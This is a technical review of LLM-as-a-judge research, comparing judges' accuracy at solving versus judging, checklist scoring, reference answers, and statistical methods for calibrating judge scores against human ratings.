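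Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the problems themselves. Overall, each model was about as accurate at solving as at judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 64.6% of the problems and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. But judging should be easier, because one of the two answers is right. If Claude had recognised the correct answer to every problem it could solve and guessed at random on the rest, it would have scored about 73%. Its actual score was lower, so being able to solve a problem evidently doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

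The relation also varied by subject, as the table shows.

| | Maths, solving | Maths, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

(The paper prints 63.3% for Llama's maths solving, but that isn't a possible share of 56 problems. The figures for maths and reasoning seem to have swapped places.)

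All four models were better at judging maths solutions than at solving the problems themselves, though Llama's margin was only one problem. All four were worse at judging code than at writing it. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in maths are easier to identify. A judge that can't run a program has to trace it step by step, and a single wrong boundary condition can be hard to spot.

Models that reason before answering have largely closed the coding gap. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, judged all 42 coding pairs correctly and scored 80.9% overall. It did worst on general knowledge, at 67.5%, probably because reasoning can't supply facts the model lacks. In January 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench* listed scores of up to 84.2%, but it doesn't describe how they were obtained. It lists DeepSeek-R1 at 80.5%, compared with 73.1% in Tan and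 colleagues' test, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

A judge's score also depends on which model's mistakes it has to find. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8% when Tan and colleagues built the pairs from Claude's answers instead of GPT-4o's. A developer who uses a model to check its own work should expect it to miss more errors than its overall score suggests.

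The link between solving a task and judging it may not hold for every kind of work. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested a prediction about how a task's solvability affects judges' errors on the work of AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. The relationship ran in opposite directions in different domains.

### When there is much to check

To check a summary for factual consistency, a judge must compare every claim with the source article, but it can mostly assess coherence from the summary alone. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* examined whether people and models find the same parts of summary evaluation difficult. It compared SummEval's expert and crowd ratings with ratings from 17 language models that have 0.8 to 14 billion parameters.

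The method fits a statistical model to each group's ratings separately. When rater r scores summary i on criterion d, the log odds of a score of c + 1 rather than c are

log[P(c + 1)/P(c)] = θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d − τ_c,

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the severity of the criterion, and τ the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. The fitted model gives an expected score for every rating. If it expects a 4.2 and the rater gives a 2, the rating is off by 2.2. The average size of these gaps across a group's raters measures how hard a summary is to judge on that criterion, after allowing for strict raters and bad summaries. A case counts as hard if its average gap is above the group's median.

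| | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Consistency was harder for the models, while coherence was harder for people. The difference for consistency rose slightly, to 26 percentage points, when the comparison included only the experts and the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters, so the smallest models didn't cause it. In that comparison, the two groups' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but their measures of difficulty had a correlation of only 0.09. A model judge can therefore rank summaries much as people do but have difficulty with different cases than they do.

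The percentages are relative, because the method always classes half of each group's cases as hard. If more consistency cases are hard for the models, fewer cases can be hard under the other criteria, which exaggerates the contrast with coherence. The method also assigns each summary a single quality value for all four criteria. Suppose everyone gives a fluent but false summary a 5 for fluency and a 1 for consistency. Both scores are far from what the method predicts, so the summary looks hard to judge even though nobody disagreed. The paper acknowledges that its measure can reflect poor model fit as well as real difficulty.

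Other details do suggest that checking facts was part of the problem. The researchers trained a classifier to find the cases that were easy for people and hard for models. For consistency, its most useful clues included the number of digits, sentences and negations, and the length of the article. The classifier was only modestly successful. Given one such case and one other, it ranked them correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

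A record of an agent's work can contain much more to check than a news article. *AgentJudgeBench* has 3,808 workflows in which agents call software tools and later steps depend on earlier ones. On the hard tasks, the accuracy of judges that had no correct result to compare with levelled off at 77% to 82%, regardless of model size. The limit may come from missing information rather than a lack of ability, since a record of tool calls doesn't always show which result was right.

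Long records are not necessarily harder to judge than short texts. Dev and colleagues tested four judges on 32 edited agent transcripts, half of which contained a violation. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 91%, higher than on their yes-or-no safety benchmarks, but those benchmarks included formatting changes and paraphrases that the transcript tests did not. The judges made different kinds of errors. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test, missed 5 of the 16 violations and flagged 1 clean transcript, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 violations and flagged 4 clean transcripts.

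None of these studies isolates the effect of the amount of material, because longer tasks also tend to be harder to solve. A better experiment would add irrelevant pages to the record while keeping the question and the error the same.

### Which gaps newer models have closed

On clear yes-or-no criteria, the best judges now agree with people nearly as often as people agree with each other. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol checked 180 replies from AI assistants against lists of requirements. It agreed with the majority of three annotators on 89.3% of the verdicts, while pairs of annotators agreed on 89.8%.

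The paper calls these the same level, although matching a majority is easier than matching one person. When three people split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so an average disagreement of 10.2% between pairs means the annotators split on 15.3% of verdicts. Each was in the minority on about a third of those, so agreed with the majority 94.9% of the time. That figure is inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, but it suggests that a small gap remains.

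Even strong models are less reliable on ambiguous cases. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges mark exam answers with the answer key supplied, GPT-5.5 gave the correct verdict 99.7% of the time on questions where nearly all judge designs agreed, but 63.1% of the time on ambiguous ones. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b reached 83.0% on the ambiguous questions, so a newer or more capable model isn't always the better choice for them.

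Strong and weak models also still differ in how well they judge conversations with several turns. *RankJudge* (2026) rates judges on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead normally means odds of ten to one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1959, and the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 762. The weakest judges often defaulted to a diagnosis of evasion, giving it far more often than it was correct.

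A judge can also become less reliable as the models it judges improve. Li had judges from three providers assess code changes by 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 real software issues, and checked their verdicts against the software's test results. The judges were more likely to accept a failed change when it came from a more capable agent, even after controlling for the task. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, the average rank correlation between capability and wrongful acceptance was 0.94. Better agents probably make more plausible mistakes, so a judge that was accurate enough for an older agent may need retesting on a newer one.

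## Splitting a judgement into smaller questions and supplying reference answers

Complex tasks are hard to judge partly because the judge has to weigh many things at once and may not know the right answer. A checklist helps with the first problem by replacing one overall score with yes-or-no questions and adding up the answers. A reference answer helps with the second by giving the judge a correct answer to compare with.

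### How errors add up

Suppose a checklist has ten lines and the judge is right about each line 95% of the time, with independent errors. It gets all ten lines right 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and at least nine right 91% of the time, so the total is rarely off by more than one point. The errors also pull totals slightly toward the middle. A text that meets k lines gets an average total of 0.95k + 0.05(10 − k) = 0.5 + 0.9k, so a text that deserves a 10 averages 9.5 and one that deserves a 0 averages 0.5.

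Some benchmarks pass a text only if it meets every line of a checklist. If a judge is right on 95% of lines and its errors are independent, a text that meets all ten lines passes only 60% of the time, so a perfect system would seem to fail 40% of its tasks. A text that misses one line passes 3% of the time, because the judge must get that line wrong and the other nine right. To pass 95% of perfect texts, the judge would have to be right on 99.5% of lines.

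Real errors can lean in one direction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check constructed answers to science questions against ten-line checklists. On the 180 answers with readable output, it was wrong on 4.7% of lines, almost the same rate as in the example. But in 84 of its 85 errors, it passed a line that it should have failed. For instance, it credited one answer about refrigerators with describing an expansion valve that the answer never mentions. The judge gave nine answers full marks when only six deserved them, so the all-lines verdict was too lenient here rather than too strict.

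The errors were also clustered. Three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of them, and five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25. The variance in errors per answer was 0.72, compared with 0.47 if the errors were independent, so the totals are less steady. However, rewriting a few bad lines could remove a large share of the errors.

### Agreement on lines and on whole tasks

*MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn a rule from pictures, manuals or videos and apply it to a new case. Three judges marked each answer against a list of requirements, and a task counted as solved only if the answer met every requirement on its list. The table shows how often each pair of judges agreed.

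| | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lines | 92.5% | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Whole tasks | 90.5% | 87.1% | 90.7% |

Agreement on tasks is lower because one disputed line can reverse the verdict. The gap looks small because most answers fail, often on several lines, so two judges can disagree about one line and still both fail the answer. Correcting for chance agreement widens the gap. The six models in the main test met an average of 67% of the requirements and solved 19% of the tasks. At those rates, the judges' average kappa would be roughly 0.82 for lines and 0.66 for tasks.

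### CheckEval against G-Eval

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a different method from the similarly named Check-Eval, compared a checklist directly with G-Eval. For each criterion, people write three to five questions, such as "Does the summary present information in a logical order?" GPT-4o adds variations and more specific questions, then filters out duplicates and questions that don't fit the criterion. This leaves 20 to 35 questions per criterion, and the score is the share of yes answers.

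The final version, which Lee and colleagues published in November 2025, tests both methods with 12 judges. The table shows some of the judges' average Spearman correlations with human ratings on SummEval.

| | G-Eval | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Small | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

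On Topical-Chat, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.55. The checklist helped most where G-Eval had done badly, and it barely changed the results of the best judges.

Some of the gain probably comes from the checklist's finer scale. A checklist of 26 questions has 27 possible scores. Lee and colleagues ran G-Eval at temperature 0 with one answer per text, so it returned whole numbers without the probability weighting that breaks ties. Averaging three G-Eval answers did not raise the correlation, but they tried this only with Mistral Large on Topical-Chat, where the two methods were already almost equal.

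The reported gain in consistency is larger. On SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha across the 12 judges was 0.09 with G-Eval and 0.48 with the checklist. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the checklist figure appears to measure agreement on single questions and the G-Eval figure agreement on whole scores. Lee and colleagues therefore also reduced G-Eval's scores to "high" and "low", which gave an alpha of 0.11 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28. With two categories and this many ratings, alpha and kappa should be almost identical, as they are for the checklist, so G-Eval's alpha is probably wrong. The checklist still has a clear advantage by kappa, at 0.48 against 0.28.

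### Objections to checklists

A judge can answer every question correctly and still give a bad score if the checklist leaves out important criteria, as the model-written checklists in RubricBench often did. In a small test of CheckEval, three people answered the checklist questions for 20 summaries. Their totals correlated at 0.69 with SummEval's original ratings, so even with human judges the checklist did not fully reproduce people's overall scores. Some of the difference may be noise in the ratings.

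Yes-or-no answers also lose detail. If the first half of a long report is clear and the second half is muddled, neither answer to "Is the text easy to follow?" describes it well.

The questions' weights are usually arbitrary. CheckEval counts every question equally, so if GPT-4o writes twice as many questions about grammar as about readability, grammar counts twice as much. Lee and colleagues tried learning the weights from 20% of the SummEval ratings, and the average correlation fell for 10 of the 12 judges. That may have been too little data for so many weights. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software package that implements published checklist methods, supports three ways of scoring, so totals from two methods may not be comparable.

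Checklist questions can also overlap. CheckEval's examples include "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" and a more specific question about proper nouns, so a sentence with one misspelled name would fail both. A long checklist may therefore contain much less independent information than its length suggests.

Rewording the prompt can also change the answer to each line of a checklist. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.057 for factual questions. If each line changed independently at that rate, rewording a ten-line checklist would change at least one answer for 44% of texts. This matters less for a total score, where changes can cancel out, than for a verdict that requires a text to pass every line.

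Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, found that the benefit of checklists depends on the task. They gave eight judges checklists that GPT-4o had written using six different methods. Each judge answered the questions and then gave its own overall verdict; software did not add up the answers. When choosing the better of two texts, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. When scoring one text from 1 to 5, every judge got both its best and its worst results with checklists. No method of writing checklists was consistently better than the others.

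Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist lines one at a time to see which ones lowered agreement with people. In checklists that had lowered agreement overall, about 40% of the lines were harmful by this test, though most had only a small effect. Many of the harmful lines looked reasonable and matched criteria that people had written, which the researchers take as a sign of inconsistent human ratings. Chance is another likely explanation, because if removing a line has almost no real effect, random variation alone will make many lines look slightly harmful.

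### Internal consistency is not accuracy

Exam designers often check whether the questions on a test give consistent results, and some researchers now apply the same statistics to judges. For yes-or-no questions, the usual one is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) · [1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²].

K is the number of lines, pⱼ is the share of texts that pass line j, and s² is the variance of the totals. The coefficient is high when texts that pass one line tend to pass the others.

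A judge can have a high KR-20 and still be inaccurate. If a judge ignored the checklist, passing long answers on every line and failing short answers on every line, its verdicts would be perfectly consistent across lines and KR-20 would be 1.

A low value does not mean that the judge is inaccurate either. In Zhu's experiment, KR-20 was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. The correct verdicts contain no errors, so the modest value comes from the answers and the checklists. Most answers contained a random selection of the ten points, so knowing that an answer met one checklist line did little to predict whether it met another.

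Zhu then simulated sets of answers with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%. KR-20 was 0.01 when all the answers had the same expected quality and 0.68 when quality varied widely. A judge that was wrong on 10% of lines got 0.451 on one set, and one that was wrong on 20% got 0.457 on a more varied set.

The same problem affects the minimum of 0.7 that *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* sets for its reliability measure. The study varies the prompt, which does reveal something about the judge. But as Zhu points out, the measure also depends on how much the texts differ in quality, so a judge could fall below 0.7 only because the texts are similar in quality. To find out whether a judge is accurate, someone has to compare its answers with correct ones, preferably line by line and counting wrongful passes and wrongful fails separately.

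### References for questions with one right answer

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Asking it to solve the problem before judging reduced this to 6. It still often copied mistakes from the answers it was judging, so Zheng and colleagues had it solve each problem in a separate call and added that solution to the judging prompt as a reference, which reduced the failures to 3.

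This is an early result from ten questions, and the difference between 6 and 3 could be chance. The judge also used its own answer as the reference, and that answer might be wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that using the judge's own answer as a reference improved its verdicts when that answer was right and made them worse when it was wrong. References written by experts, like those in Krumdick and colleagues' study, largely avoid this problem.

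*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) separates the effect of a reference from that of the source material. In its experiment, a judge looked for errors in answers to factual questions and in sentences from news summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Extra material the judge saw | Factual questions | News summaries | Correct summary sentences flagged as errors |
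|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.645 | 0.565 | 80% |
| Source text | 0.852 | 0.769 | 31% |
| Reference answer or summary | 0.919 | 0.552 | 85% |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.618 | 70% |

On factual questions, the judge did better with the reference answer than with the source. Part of this advantage is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to recognise. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

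### References for tasks with many good answers

On news summaries, giving the judge only the reference summary didn't help, and adding the reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated the reference as a list of everything that could be true. Suppose the article says a company lost money and replaced its chief executive, and the reference mentions only the loss. A summary sentence about the new chief executive is correct but has no support in the reference, so the judge flags it. This test used one dataset and one judge, though two repeat runs with the reference gave nearly the same results.

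Factual questions can have the same problem when the reference is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that reference-based judging of 624 answers produced 5 wrongful passes and 66 wrongful fails, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. For 26 correct answers that reference-based judging had marked wrong, judges given only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while those given relevant facts instead gave 0.65 to 0.78.

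References can still help with open-ended tasks if the prompt explains how to use them. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that just adding a reference to a pairwise prompt helps modestly. Its prompts work better because they tell the judge to choose the answer closer to the reference in quality and content, and to check that the answer follows the user's instructions. The reference here is an example of a good answer, whereas the judge of news summaries used it as evidence about the facts.

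### When the reference is wrong

A judge may follow a wrong reference. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges marked students' work using deliberately false solutions. Some correct answers got almost no marks because they differed from the false solution. The false solutions did less harm to the ranking of answers. Gemini's rank correlation with human marks was 0.845 without a solution and 0.744 with a false one. A rank correlation alone would therefore hide much of the damage to the marks.

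Judges can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and measured whether judges graded according to the new references. The judges often relied on what they had learned in training instead, and the usual prompt changes did not fix this.

The difference may come from how sure the judge is of the answer. A model may have seen the answer to a simple factual question many times in training, but it is less likely to know the solution to a particular physics problem. Neither study tests this explanation. A judge that ignores a mistaken reference can give the right grade, but it makes errors when it ignores a correct reference because its own knowledge is out of date.

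## Calibrating individual scores against human ratings

A judge with a good rubric and a correct reference answer can still use its scale differently from people. It might never give a score below 3, for example, or score everything half a point too high. Calibration corrects this after the judge has finished scoring. Researchers collect human ratings for a small set of texts, called the anchor set, run the judge on the same texts, and fit a formula that converts judge scores into human ones. They can then apply the formula to the judge's scores for texts that no person has rated. G-Eval's probability-weighted score is not calibrated in this sense, because it uses no human ratings. The goal is to correct each score, which is harder than correcting only an average.

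### A worked example

Suppose a judge gives three summaries 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, and people give them 2, 3 and 4. Each half point from the judge corresponds to a full point from people, so the formula is

human = 2 × judge − 4.

A new summary with a judge score of 3.8 gets a calibrated score of 3.6.

If someone rewords the prompt and every judge score rises by 0.3, the same summary gets a 4.1, which the old formula turns into 4.2. That is 0.6 too high, because the slope of 2 doubles the shift. The new prompt needs its own formula, human = 2 × judge − 4.6. A calibration therefore applies only to one judge and one prompt, and a steeper slope increases the error when either changes.

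### Two ways to fit a line

Real anchors don't fall exactly on a line, so there is a choice of which line to use. One method matches the mean and spread of the human ratings. If the judge's scores have mean m_J and standard deviation s_J, and the human ratings have mean m_H and standard deviation s_H, the calibrated score is

g(j) = m_H + (s_H/s_J)(j − m_J).

The other method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest squared errors on the anchors. Its slope is also multiplied by r, the Pearson correlation between judge and human scores:

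g(j) = m_H + r(s_H/s_J)(j − m_J).

In the worked example r is 1, so the two lines are the same. If r were 0.5, with the same means and spreads, a judge score of 4.0 would become 4.0 by the first method and 3.5 by least squares. Least squares moves scores towards the average because a weak judge's high score is partly luck. This gives the best guess for a single text, but too few texts get very high or very low calibrated scores.

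Matching the spread avoids the bunching but is less accurate than least squares. Its average squared error is 2(1 − r)s_H², compared with (1 − r²)s_H² for least squares. Giving every text the average human rating has an error of s_H², so when r is below 0.5, matching the spread is less accurate for individual texts than ignoring the judge.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) had four models rate the success of 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers. They compared the ratings with scores based on the participants' own survey answers. The best judge's ratings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32 with the survey-based scores.

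The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the judges' scores and the human scores on conversations outside the anchor set, with anchors chosen at random. This distance is the average amount scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it does not depend on which conversation got which score.

| | 8 anchors | 32 anchors | 128 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
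| Least-squares line | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Matching mean and spread | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Line that minimises the distance | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The least-squares line did worse than no calibration, as expected with such weak judges, because it squeezes their scores together. Züfle and colleagues recommend matching the mean and spread with a fixed set of 32 anchors, which they selected by trying 1,000 random sets. This is a reasonable way to put different judges on a common scale, but with a correlation near 0.3, a single conversation's calibrated score is a poor estimate of how its participants would rate it.

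### Curves and quantiles

A line can't fit a judge that separates bad texts well but gives nearly all good ones a 5. Isotonic regression allows any shape that never goes down. It chooses g to minimise

Σ (hᵢ − g(jᵢ))²,

where hᵢ and jᵢ are the human and judge scores of anchor i, and a higher judge score may not get a lower output. Suppose texts with judge scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 have average human ratings of 1.8, 3.4, 3.0 and 4.5. The averages for 3 and 4 are in the wrong order, so the method merges them. If the two groups are equally large, both scores become 3.2.

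Quantile matching compares positions in the two distributions. Let F_J(j) be the share of judge scores at or below j, and F_H the same for human ratings. The calibrated score is

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)).

If 10% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower and 10% of the human ratings are 2 or lower, a judge's 3 becomes a 2. A weakness of the formula is that it always converts the judge's highest score to the highest human rating in the anchor set, because all of the judge's scores are at or below that score. If a lenient judge gives 60% of texts a 5 and people give a 5 to only 20%, all of the judge's 5s remain 5s.

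*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested a version of quantile matching that updates after every new human rating. It compared this version with other calibration methods, 17 in all, on five datasets with five-point scales, including SummEval with G-Eval's prompts. The main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. The table shows median results on texts not used for fitting. The uncalibrated figures were calculated from the published improvements.

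| | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Quantile matching on score distributions | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Average of the nearest anchors | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Least-squares line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

Calibrating with nearly any sensible method removes about a quarter to a third of the error, and which method is used matters much less. Quantile matching is clearly better only on the Wasserstein distance, which it is designed to reduce. Isotonic regression increases that distance because it predicts averages, which bunches scores together, as a least-squares line does.

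Subasic and colleagues rank quantile matching first overall. It wins 7 of 15 combinations of dataset and measure in their results table, although they report 11 in their conclusion. They also appear to have reported each updating method's score at its best point on the held-out texts, which gives those methods an unfair advantage over methods like isotonic regression that were fitted and scored only once. In another comparison that averaged over the whole process, quantile matching had an error of 0.61, and the best of the methods fitted once had 0.63.

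A single calibration formula works less well when the rubric varies. BiGGen-Bench, which has separate rubrics, was the hardest dataset to calibrate for almost every method. A judge may be strict on one rubric and lenient on another, so a formula fitted to both will be wrong for each. Subasic and colleagues recommend calibrating each criterion separately.

### Methods that report their uncertainty

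A calibrated score of 3.6 looks precise, but people might have given the text anything from a 3 to a 5. A Bayesian model can estimate this range. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, uses the line

h = α + βj + error, where the error is normal with standard deviation σ.

The method starts with a mild assumption that the judge is roughly right (α near 0 and β near 1), then updates it using the anchors to give a range of plausible values for α, β and σ. When there are several rubrics, the method can also include the assumption that their lines are similar, so anchors from the other rubrics help estimate the line for a rubric with only five. Morandi describes this extension but does not test it.

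With 100 anchors, the estimates were α = 1.10, β = 0.86 and σ = 0.48. A judge score of 3 therefore becomes 3.68, and about 95% of individual texts with that judge score should have a true score within 0.94 of this (2.74 to 4.62). The line itself is much more certain, to within about 0.1 near the middle of the data. More anchors would make the line more precise but would hardly narrow the range for one text, because that range comes from the judge's own errors.

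Morandi suggests an alert when there is more than a 5% chance that the slope β is below 0.3, because such a judge barely tracks human judgments of quality. Checking the correlation would be safer, because the slope also depends on how spread out the judge's scores are. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings and twice their spread would have a slope of 0.3.

The study's main experiment compares the Bayesian line with a neural flow, a small neural network that can bend the scale into almost any smooth shape. The table shows results on 200 held-out texts. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two score distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical.

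| | Anchors | Mean absolute error | Pearson correlation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Bayesian line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Bayesian line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural flow | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Neural flow | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

Morandi recommends the line for small anchor sets and the flow for sets of a thousand or more. But the line with 100 anchors achieved 91% of the error reduction that the flow achieved with 1,500. Few projects would collect 1,400 more ratings to reduce the error by another 0.036 points.

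Even that gain may not carry over to real judges. The experiment used a formula that distorted GPT-4's scores in place of a real judge, and the undistorted scores in place of human ratings. Morandi built a curve into the formula that a straight line could not fit, so the experiment shows that a flow can learn such a curve, but it does not show that real judges' scores are distorted in this way.

### Predicting the probability of each human score

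All these methods treat the gap between a 1 and a 2 as a number like any other. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, instead predict how likely people are to give each score. Their method, Bridge, assumes that every text has a hidden quality z and that

P(human score ≤ k) = σ(α_k − z), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The cut-offs α_k separate each score from the next. On a three-point scale with cut-offs of −1 and 1, a text with z = 0.5 has an 18% chance of a 1, a 44% chance of a 2 and a 38% chance of a 3.

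Bridge first finds the hidden quality z_J that best explains the judge's own score distribution. It then assumes that

z_J = βz + γx,

where x is a feature of the text, such as its length, and γ is how much that feature sways the judge compared with people. The human ratings in the anchor set determine α, β and γ. Leaving out the features gives a simpler version that needs fewer ratings.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested this simpler version with six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on BiGGen-Bench and on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers. They used between 20 and 320 human labels and repeated each test with ten random selections. Averaged over the judges, Bridge predicted human verdicts better than the judges' raw probabilities did. An ordinary logistic regression on those probabilities also improved the predictions. Bridge did at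 least as well as the regression, and its advantage was larger on BiGGen-Bench.

In the version with features, all six judges gave longer answers lower scores than people did, after allowing for the other features. This is surprising because other researchers have often found that judges favour long answers. The judges might still prefer long answers, but less strongly than people do. The data are observational, so length could also stand in for something else that people like.

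### Why calibration usually leaves the ranking alone

A strictly increasing formula keeps the texts in the same order, so it can't change the Spearman and Kendall correlations. In Subasic and colleagues' experiment, the median correlations were 0.494 and 0.450 both before and after calibration. A line with a positive slope also leaves the Pearson correlation unchanged. Morandi's flow raised the Pearson correlation from 0.896 to 0.922 by straightening a curved relationship, but the flow is also strictly increasing, so apart from small random variation it can't have improved the ranking.

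Quantile matching can't reverse the order of two texts either, because neither step of its formula ever decreases as the score rises. Morandi is therefore mistaken in warning that it may give a high-scoring text a low corrected score. The method is risky because it ignores which human rating belongs to which text. If a judge scored at random, its corrected scores would have a distribution like that of human ratings but would still be assigned to texts at random.

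For the same reason, calibration can make a weak judge look better than it is. Subasic and colleagues found that it closed 84% of the gap in mean absolute error between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5, leaving a difference of only 0.023 points. They conclude that a small calibrated judge can often replace a large one. That may be true for reporting scores, but where people give most texts a 5, a judge that always answers 5 also has a low error. (Calibration also doesn't always help small judges catch up. The gap between Qwen3.5-2B and GPT-5 grew from 0.082 to 0.197, possibly because up to 20% of the small model's outputs caused processing errors.)

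Calibration can lower a rank correlation when it creates ties. The formula in the worked example turns judge scores of 3.8 and 4.0 into 3.6 and 4.0. Rounding these to whole numbers makes both 4 and erases their order.

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined ten judges into a jury and applied isotonic regression to each judge's scores on each dataset. On one set of summaries rated for completeness, Gemini 2.5 Flash's Kendall correlation with human ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.54 because calibration turned many of its 5s into 4s. That shift could have come from rounding or from isotonic regression merging neighbouring scores. The whole jury's correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.46 on completeness and rose from 0.67 to 0.69 on whether answers stuck to their sources.

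In a few cases, all of a judge's scores were the same after calibration, so a correlation could no longer be computed. Isotonic regression does this when higher judge scores don't go with higher human ratings, because the best-fitting curve that never goes down is then flat. Anyone who needs both a ranking and scores on the human scale should rank by the original scores and keep the decimals in the calibrated ones.

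### Using more than the score

A method can improve the ranking only if it uses information that the judge's score leaves out. Bridge can use an answer's length, so two answers with the same judge score may get different calibrated scores. In Maia Polo and colleagues' tests, adding features like length improved accuracy mainly on Chatbot Arena, and most of Bridge's gains came without them.

Two older methods also did more than convert a finished score. AutoCalibrate (2023) used human ratings to improve the rubric itself, and LLM-Rubric (2024) combined a judge's answers on several criteria to predict a person's overall rating. AutoMetrics later took an approach similar to LLM-Rubric's.

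Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, go further and change the judge's internal activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer while processing a text. The activations may contain information about quality that the final score loses. At one layer, the method replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + αVa(x).

V is a small set of directions in which the activations can move, a(x) determines how far to move along each for text x, and α sets the overall strength. A simple linear model predicts a(x) from the activations and the judge's original score probabilities. The later layers then run as usual and produce new score probabilities. Training keeps the judge's parameters fixed and uses individual people's ratings instead of their average, so the judge also learns where people disagree.

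The researchers first checked whether such a correction could work by computing the ideal change for each text from its human ratings. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, this cut the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the judge's and people's score distributions from 0.565 to 0.179 over 14 benchmarks, including SummEval and Topical-Chat. (The distance runs from 0 to about 0.83.) The table shows how the method performed on new texts without using their human ratings. The rank correlations cover the 11 benchmarks with ordered scores.

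| | Distance from human distribution | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.565 | 0.449 |
| Best method that adjusts only the output | 0.377 | not reported |
| Human-residual steering | 0.352 | 0.579 |

Adjusting the output alone gives 88% of the reduction in distance from the human distribution, so steering adds little if the goal is to match that distribution. The gain in rank correlation is more important, because an adjustment that keeps scores in the same order could not have produced it. The best competing method with results for all 11 benchmarks reached a rank correlation of 0.474, and G-Eval reached 0.468. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B and three other small judges, steering brought scores closer to the human distribution than the best output adjustment did in 46 of 52 comparisons.

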